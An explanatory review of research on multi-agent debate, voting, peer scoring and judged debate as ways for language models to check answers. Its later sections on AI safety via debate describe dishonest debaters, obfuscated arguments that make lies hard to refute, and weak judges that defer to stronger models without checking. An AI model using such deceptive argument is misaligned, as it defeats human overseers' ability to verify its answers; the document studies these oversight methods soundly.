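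Suppose a model gives 60% of the weight to the right interpretation and 40% to a wrong one, then reads three wrong answers that are each three times as likely under the wrong interpretation as under the right one. The ratio of right to wrong goes from 0.6 : 0.4 to 0.6 : 10.8, which leaves the right interpretation with about 5%. If the three answers came from copies with the same misconception, they are hardly better evidence than one answer, but the model has treated them as independent. Similar models can therefore settle on a shared view whether or not it is right.

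In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) tested five copies of Llama 3.1 8B on 250 MMLU-Pro questions. After a debate, all five agreed on a wrong answer to 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% when they answered independently. A user who takes unanimity as a sign of reliability would therefore be misled far more often after a debate.

### Making the costs equal

Choi and colleagues' vote used fewer model calls than the debates it beat, which strengthens their case against debate. A win by debate is strong evidence for debate only if the vote had at least as many resources.

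Giving both methods the same number of answers isn't quite enough, because the copies in a debate also have to read one another's answers. Suppose *K* copies each write *T* answers, including the first, and from the second answer on, each copy reads what the others wrote last. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that this takes as many tokens as

*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

independent answers, where *r* is the share of the tokens in an independent attempt that belong to the answer and not to the prompt. With five copies, three answers each and *r* = 0.2, the debate writes 15 answers but costs as much as 23. In the experiment with Llama, the actual figure was about 22.

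The debate in that experiment got 56.7% of the questions right, while a vote among 16 independent answers got 58.1% with fewer tokens. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points in favor of voting to 3.5 points in favor of debate, so this test can't rule out a modest benefit from debate.

Most of what the copies read seems to have been of little use. In a control condition where Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced their messages with messages about other questions, accuracy was 55.0%, only 1.7 points lower than in the real debate.

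### Prompts and settings

Studies of debate disagree partly because debate methods have many settings. In an early comparison, *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) found that debate did not reliably beat voting and was more sensitive to its settings. When they adjusted how much the debaters agreed with one another, debate beat every other method they tried. To benefit from this, a user would have to find good settings on one set of questions, and those settings might not suit the next set.

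Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*, tested five debate methods with four models on nine benchmarks. Voting could not be used on the two programming benchmarks, because correct programs can differ too much for a simple count. With GPT-4o-mini, voting was the most accurate method on five of the other seven. Debate was more accurate on competition math, and one debate method was more accurate on a collection of exam questions.

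But the comparison is somewhat unfair to debate. The voting models were instructed to think step by step, but the models in two of the five debate methods, including the original one by Du and colleagues, were not. This instruction alone raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on MMLU from 65.3% to 80.7%. The original debate method scored 74.7% on MMLU and voting scored 82.1%, so the missing instruction could account for the whole gap. Zhang and colleagues report that adding the instruction improved the debates.

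The same study is often cited in favor of debates between different models. Du and colleagues' method averaged 76.7% over the nine tests when each turn came at random from either GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 74.3% when only GPT-4o-mini debated and 69.9% when only Llama did. Mixing the models improved this kind of debate, but GPT-4o-mini answering once, step by step, averaged 77.0%. The researchers compared the mixed debates with the average of the two models, not with the better one, and did not test a vote between the two models.

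### Hard questions and large budgets

*Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) allowed each method up to 16 answers per problem. Voting used 16 independent answers. In the debates shown in the table, eight copies of the model answered twice each, and the debate stopped early if they all agreed. MATH500 contains 500 math problems of varying difficulty, and the AIME problems are much harder.

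| Model | MATH500, voting | MATH500, debate | AIME, voting | AIME, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.5% | 59.1% | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 72.1% | 72.0% | 8.9% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.3% | 80.2% | 15.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 83.1% | 82.3% | 20.6% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.4% | 78.8% | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 79.2% | 16.7% | 13.3% |

The researchers conclude that debate becomes relatively more useful when the problems are hard and the models are weak. Their results fit this pattern, but the differences are tiny. Two years of AIME contain 60 problems, so the smallest model doubled its score by solving about one more problem.

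Their explanation is more convincing than the scores. On a hard problem, independent answers vary and the right one may appear only once, so a vote is likely to miss it. In a debate, the other copies can read that solution and recognize that it works. When just one of four copies of the 3B model started with the right answer, the debate still ended with the right answer 64% of the time. A copy that revised alone rarely changed its answer, so reading the other solutions probably caused the improvement. Debate needs to recover right answers this way to beat a large vote, but it didn't score higher on MATH500 because debates also lost some right answers and a vote could use more independent attempts.

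The best result for debate at equal processing time comes from Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*. They estimated each method's processing time, including the time to move the model's data to the processor, and tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. In one method, mixture-of-agents, several copies of the model answer, and then each writes a new answer that combines all the previous ones. After a few such layers, a final copy writes a single answer. The table gives each method's best result at up to about 20 times the processing time of one answer.

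| Method | Best arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | | 64.3% |
| Majority vote | 10 answers | 68.7% |
| Peer debate | 4 copies, 2 answers each | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 copies, 4 layers | 71.4% |

Voting stopped improving at around ten answers, while mixture-of-agents kept improving up to the largest arrangement tested. Methods in which copies read one another's work can therefore outperform voting at large budgets. For budgets up to three times that of a single answer, Wunderlich and colleagues recommend voting. For debates, they recommend adding copies (up to four) before adding rounds.

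Debate led voting by 13 questions out of 1,000, or 1.3 points, and each score has a margin of error of about three points. The researchers also chose the best of many arrangements using the same questions they report scores on, and debate and mixture-of-agents had more arrangements to choose from than voting did. Mixture-of-agents had a larger lead and also did well on a second test. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), another equal-budget study, found debate only slightly ahead of voting, with most of its wins and losses canceling out.

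Switching to a better model raised accuracy more than any of these methods. Llama 3.1 8B stayed below 53% in every arrangement, even those that cost more than a single answer from the 70B model, which scored 64.3%. All of these models are old, and none was a reasoning model. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before answering, and may already do some of the checking that debate is supposed to add.

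### The studies taken together

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined results from nine studies, including those by Choi, Smit, Zhang, Yang, Wunderlich and their colleagues. Interacting models beat a single answer in 123 comparisons that also had a voting score for the same task, but they did not beat the vote in 53 of these. In every study except the one by Wunderlich and colleagues, interacting models did worse on average than voting or another method with a similar budget.

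We can't infer from these averages how often debate helps in general, because six of the nine studies set out to test such methods skeptically and the comparisons include arrangements other than debate.

*PACE* also lists three situations in which communication can beat voting: when the models have different information, when an outside check such as a program test can accept or reject changes, and when the debaters are different models, which may make less similar errors.

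Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested the first situation with a puzzle in which five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose among four candidates. All five saw the same four clues, which favored a wrong candidate. Six more clues together pointed to the right candidate, but each copy saw only two of them. No copy could reliably solve the puzzle alone, but sharing the clues would have been enough.

Debate chose the right candidate 18.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a vote among 30 answers at nearly the same cost. Both scored below the 25% expected from guessing, and debates with messages from unrelated puzzles scored 24.8%. A single copy of the model that saw every clue scored 92.5%. Every copy mentioned both of its private clues in only 6% of the puzzles, so the group usually lacked part of the evidence. Models with different information have a reason to exchange messages, but the messages have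 to include that information. When one model can read everything, giving it all the evidence is much simpler.

### Scoring answers instead of counting them

*Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other* (Zhan, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reports the strongest result against plain voting. Five open models each answered questions from two medical exams and questions about the findings of medical papers, and included their reasoning. Every model then scored every answer, including its own, from 0 to 5, and the answer with the highest combined score won. The models did not revise their answers, so this is closer to review than to debate.

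The best team averaged 82.0% over the three tests with scoring and 76.1% with voting. The best single model, GPT-oss-20B, averaged 77.7%, and the best voting team averaged 78.9%. The researchers picked the best team using the test results, which would normally inflate its score. But scoring beat voting in all 12 teams for which they report both results, by 2.8 to 7.7 points.

One benefit of scoring is that it stops a weak model from counting as much as a strong one. The winning team included DeepSeek-LLM-7B, which averaged 43.7% alone but had one vote in four. The other models gave its answers low scores, and across the five models, average score and accuracy were closely correlated (0.91). This can't explain the whole gain, because using the most accurate single model on each test would have averaged 79.3%, 2.7 points below the winning team. The rest may come from recognizing good answers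 to individual questions, although a vote that gave stronger models more weight might also have recovered some of it.

Scoring also lets a right answer win when only one model gave it. In a vote, each model supports only its own answer, but when scoring, it reads the reasoning behind each answer and can give another model's answer a high score. Self-preference doesn't seem to matter much, because the winning team scored 82.1% when models could not score their own answers.

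But it isn't clear that the models were judging the reasoning. The scoring instructions reserve scores of 3 and above for correct answers, so a model first has to decide whether an answer is right. It may do this by solving the question again and comparing results. In that case, each score is partly another vote, and the method benefits from the extra votes.

Scoring also takes much more compute than voting, even though a score is usually shorter than an answer. A team of four makes 20 calls, 4 for answers and 16 for scores, while voting takes only the 4 answer calls. Zhan and colleagues did not compare the method with a vote that used the same amount of compute.

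Their voting results also look suspiciously low. Ties went to the answer generated first, so a vote between two models should match the accuracy of whichever model came first. But on the questions about medical papers, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-oss-20B scored 75.4% and 70.6% individually and only 67.2% as a voting pair. Something other than the stated rule must have affected the votes, so the advantage of scoring may be smaller than it appears. A fairer test would fix the tie rule, give voting the same budget, and weight each model's vote by its accuracy on separate questions.

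## Debate before a judge

Voting and scoring rely on models that can answer the question reasonably well themselves. In judged debate, the judge may not be able to answer alone, but each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

### The argument for it

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed judged debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check. Applied to a single answer, their argument goes roughly like this:

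1. Some answers are too hard for the judge to check without help.
2. The judge may still recognize a flaw when someone points it out. A judge who had accepted $80 as the price of the coat would probably reconsider after reading that the cut applies to the raised price of $100.
3. The alleged flaw may not be real, so the other debater has to be able to respond. The exchange continues until it reaches a point that the judge can settle.
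4. Only one debater can win, so each gains by exposing the other's false statements.
5. Lying is harder than exposing a lie, because a liar has to defend every part of a false story and the opponent needs only one flaw.
6. The best strategy is therefore to tell the truth, and the judge can trust the winner.

Irving and colleagues call step 5 their central claim and accept that only experiments can show where it holds. Step 2 also depends on the judge, because people may hold on to false beliefs or lose track of a long technical exchange.

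"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They don't have to list every advantage of both places, because if Alice had a better objection to Bali, she would have used it. A short debate between strong opponents can therefore replace a very long list of arguments.

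The same idea works for calculations that are far too long for the judge to do. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers up to a million, when there are 78,498. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. Her two counts have to add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice splits that half in the same way, and after at most 20 splits they reach a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

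In a debate with two statements, Alice wins on question *q* if she can make a statement *x* that the judge *H* accepts whatever reply *y* Bob gives:

there is an *x* such that for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

Each further statement in a debate adds another "there is" or "for every" to the question. Irving and colleagues show that if the debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who can only check one written solution is limited to NP, which is probably much smaller. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy, since real models don't play perfectly and people are not algorithms.

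### Arguments too tangled to refute

Bob can win the debate about primes only if he knows which count is wrong. If he can't count the primes either, he may be sure that the total is false but unable to say where the mistake is. A dishonest debater can exploit this by splitting an easy question into parts that neither side can solve. Step 5 then fails, because exposing the lie is harder than telling it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it came up in early debate experiments.

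In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose different rules. One debater, the prover, splits the claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true, without having to find the false one. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The opponent would have to guess the false step under the old rules, but under the new rules the estimator can give every step a 99% probability of being true, and the prover can't show that any of these estimates is unreasonable. A 1% doubt about each of the 100 steps adds up to serious doubt about the conclusion, so the argument fails.

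Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computation. But some correct arguments fail too. An honest prover is sure to win only with a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts. A correct proof with 100 steps might not qualify. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in how the main theorem of an earlier version defined stability.

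### Experiments with a hidden text

Testing the theory properly requires debaters that are better than the judge at the task. In 2018 such models mostly did not exist, so Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge lacks. In their small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were random, it recognized 59.4% of the digits. In the debates, an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. They could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time.

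In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't read the story, but a program marked every quotation that matched the text exactly.

The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues alone for an answer and the judge can ask it questions. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge would score 50% by always believing it, which makes consultancy fairly easy to beat.

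| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Debate helped both human and model judges. When Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive, the model judge became more accurate, whereas more persuasive consultants, who argue without an opponent, made it less accurate. This supports the claim that having an opponent favors the correct answer, at least on this task.

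But much of the benefit came from the quotations. The judge's accuracy fell when the debaters could argue but not quote, and it was highest when they could only quote. The debaters' own arguments apparently helped the one defending the wrong answer more than the one defending the right answer. Khan and colleagues also point out that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different story.

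Debate can improve a judge's accuracy much more easily when the text is hidden from the judge. A judge that can't see the story is close to guessing, so any accurate quotation gives it information it couldn't otherwise get. If the judge can see everything, as is usually the case when one model reviews another's program or calculation, a debater can only point out something the judge has overlooked or misunderstood. When the text is available, it is better to let the judge read it, since a model judge with the story scored 92.5% without any debate.

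In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Pro debate questions from nine tasks before four judges. In three of the tasks, only the debaters could read an article containing the answer. In the other six, which included math, logic and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

Debate beat consultancy across the tasks. With a hidden article, it also beat the judge answering alone, except when the judge was the weakest model, Gemma 7B. Reading the article was better still for every judge. On the text questions with nothing hidden, the results were mixed:

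| Judge | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues suspect that Gemma was too weak to follow the debates. Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters, so it had less to gain from their arguments.

The researchers also had the model argue for the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to ordinary use. When the model argued alone, it persuaded the judge about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When it had an opponent, the judge was much more likely to notice a wrong answer, but also somewhat more likely to reject a right one. Since the model had usually chosen correctly, debate didn't raise overall accuracy.

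The models in both studies are very old, so the percentages are weak evidence of what a current judge could do. The difference between hidden and visible information still matters for interpreting newer results.

### A null result in February 2026

Elasky and Nakasako tested judged debate on programming tasks and on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require a model to infer a rule from a few colored grids and apply it to a new one. GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B. The judges saw the tasks and the proposed answers. The debaters had no assigned sides, and a judge that saw two answers could declare both right or both wrong.

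Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, tied in four and did better in one. Showing the judge only the strong models' proposed answers, without any arguments, generally worked as well as either method or better, so the useful information was in the answers rather than the arguments.

The worst results came on programming tasks where both GPT-5-mini debaters had written wrong programs. The judge, GPT-5-nano, was right 62% of the time after consultancy and 11% after debate. Elasky and Nakasako suggested that a judge watching two confident opponents concludes that one of them must be right.

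In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal put much of the blame on faulty tests. Their automated review of BigCodeBench, the source of the programming tasks, flagged problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and last day. January 1 to January 10 is ten dates, but the test expected nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten and the judge approved them, but this counted as an error by the judge.

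This is a convincing explanation for some of the programming results, though the February experiment had already used a partly repaired version of the tasks. But it can't explain all 11 losses. Only eight of the 16 comparisons used programming tasks, so at least three losses were on the puzzles.

### Five pairs of models in May 2026

Elasky and colleagues tested debate on 976 programming-contest problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI. One model wrote an answer, and the same model, acting as a reviewer, stated whether it agreed and why. The writer and reviewer then made two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model from the same family judged whether the answer was right. The judge saw the whole problem but could not run code.

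The baseline was again consultancy, but here the consultant defended its own answer, which is fairer than forcing it to defend a wrong answer half the time. The reviewer could also agree with the writer, so the setup was closer to a review with a separate judge than to a contest between two sides.

The researchers scored the judges by *macro-F1*. For the verdict "right", the F1 score is

F1 = 2*h* / (2*h* + *e* + *m*)

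where *h* is the number of right answers that the judge approved, *e* the number of wrong answers that it approved, and *m* the number of right answers that it rejected. A second F1 score does the same for the verdict "wrong", and macro-F1 is the average of the two.

Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 70%, but its F1 score is 0.82 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.41. Another judge approves 63 of the right answers and rejects 15 of the 30 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 78% and a macro-F1 of 0.71. A gain of eight points in accuracy can therefore appear as one of 30 points in macro-F1 if the first judge hardly ever rejects anything.

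The table shows ordinary accuracy as well, calculated from the study's error counts. "Reviewer" is how often the reviewer's own verdict was right.

| Writer and reviewer | Judge | Task | Judge, answer only | Judge, consultancy | Judge, debate | Reviewer | Macro-F1 gain, debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 78.3% | 80.5% | 87.9% | 89.3% | 14.0 points |
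| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 75.8% | 80.8% | 91.7% | 90.8% | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 63.0% | 69.7% | 80.7% | 78.2% | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 83.3% | 81.9% | 83.1% | 79.7% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 74.9% | 76.4% | 77.6% | 76.3% | −0.2 points |

Of the five results, only the first three gains are statistically significant. Debate also raised the first three judges' accuracy by 7 to 11 points, so the improvement isn't just a product of the scoring method. Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong answers. With Gemini, for example, the judge wrongly approved 18.3% of all answers after consultancy and 8.3% after debate, and it rejected hardly any right answers in either case.

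Elasky and colleagues report gains of 7 to 16 points. The lower figure comes from the first pair, which gained only 7.3 points when the researchers repeated the judging with a simpler prompt. They had originally told the judge to distrust the writer's defense and look for a failing input, which apparently made Qwen3.5-35B worse at judging when it heard only the writer (consultancy). With the simpler prompt, its score rose from 69.2% to 77.4% after consultancy but only from 83.3% to 84.7% after debate.

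Debate's lead shrank further when Qwen3.5-122B, a stronger judge, replaced the smaller one and read the same transcripts. The lead fell to 3.3 points with the original prompt and to an insignificant 1.9 with the simpler one. The two judges scored about the same after debate, so the lead shrank because the stronger judge scored higher without it.

The gains did not come merely from giving the judge more to read. On the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues tried two independent consultants, each with its own answer. This made no significant difference for the larger Qwen pair and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points for the smaller pair.

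### When the judge gains from the criticism

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The first is that the reviewer must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer. In the three pairs where debate helped, the reviewer was 11 to 15 points more accurate than the judge alone. In the smaller Qwen pair the two were about equally accurate, and gpt-oss-120B as reviewer was less accurate than gpt-oss-20B judging alone.

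Working alone, gpt-oss-120B solved 67.7% of the problems and gpt-oss-20B solved 59.0%. But as a reviewer, the larger model approved too many wrong programs, so the judge had little to gain from its reviews.

The second condition is that the judge must check the criticism instead of just summarizing it. Claude Opus read samples of the judges' reasoning and recorded whether they had done work of their own, such as tracing the program or trying a new input. These are the rates among correct verdicts:

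| Judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and first criticism | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The last two judges did check most answers when there was no reviewer. They checked much less often when they could read a reviewer's criticism, as if the reviewer had already checked the answer.

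One programming problem asks for a tree with a given number of nodes and a given total size of its subtrees. Qwen3.5-122B's program accepted totals that were too small for any such tree. When the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, was given only the program, it reran the examples from the problem and approved it. When the judge also had the reviewer's explanation that a tree with three nodes has a total of at least 5, it tested a smaller total, found that the program failed, and rejected it.

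In one problem judged by gpt-oss-20B, the program printed 4 for the input 0, when the correct output was 1. The reviewer identified this input but misstated what the program would print. The judge replied that the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1, and approved it with 99% confidence. The program had no such rule. The judge didn't trace the code, so the valid counterexample didn't help.

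This is a problem for step 2 of the original argument, because pointing out a flaw helps only if the judge makes the effort to look and can recognize it.

The checking rates cover only correct verdicts, so they don't measure how often a judge catches a reviewer's mistake, which we need to know before trusting the judge. No person verified Claude's labels, but the drop from 82% to 16% is too large for a few labeling errors to explain.

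In the three pairs that gained accuracy, the judge's final accuracy was within about three points of the reviewer's. A judge that copied the reviewer's verdict would have done about as well, so here too it would be simpler to ask the stronger model directly. A separate judge is more useful when we have reason not to trust the stronger model, but this experiment didn't include reviewers that were trying to mislead.

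### Rebuttals added nothing

Elasky and colleagues also tested a short version in which judges saw only the answer and the reviewer's first criticism. In the three pairs that gained from debate, the judge reached the same verdict as after the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases, and macro-F1 did not differ significantly. For the larger Qwen pair, the short version cost about two cents per problem and the full debate about six, not counting the original answer.

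Earlier studies also found no clear benefit from longer debates. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three, and the model judges in Khan and colleagues' study did best after one or two.

Rebuttals matter most when a criticism is false. On the puzzles, the reviewers objected to a right answer in less than 2% of all cases, so there were few false criticisms to rebut. On the programming problems, they did so in 3% to 11% of cases, but a rebuttal didn't always help. In one debate, the reviewer skipped a step when tracing a correct program and claimed that the program failed. The writer pointed out the missing step, but the reviewer repeated the same faulty trace.

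These results concern judging a finished answer. Rebuttals might still be valuable in training, or when the writer has information that the reviewer lacks.

### Why five pairs cannot establish a rule

The two conditions fit all five pairs, but Elasky and colleagues warn that five is too few to establish a general rule. Both conditions held in three pairs and neither held in two, so we can't tell whether one would be enough. The pairs that gained also had the more capable models. Both pairs that didn't gain were tested on programming problems, while two of the three that gained were tested on puzzles. The two null results don't rule out small benefits, since the experiment couldn't reliably detect gains smaller than about three to five points.

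The researchers suggest that anyone considering such a system first test it on problems with known answers. The test would measure whether the reviewer judges these problems better than the judge does alone, and whether the judge checks what the reviewer tells it. The problems should resemble those the system will be used on, because the results could differ for another kind of task.

In every pair, the writer, reviewer and judge came from the same model family. A reviewer from another family might have different blind spots, but its objections might be harder for the judge to follow. The researchers planned to test such combinations but don't seem to have published results as of early December 2026.
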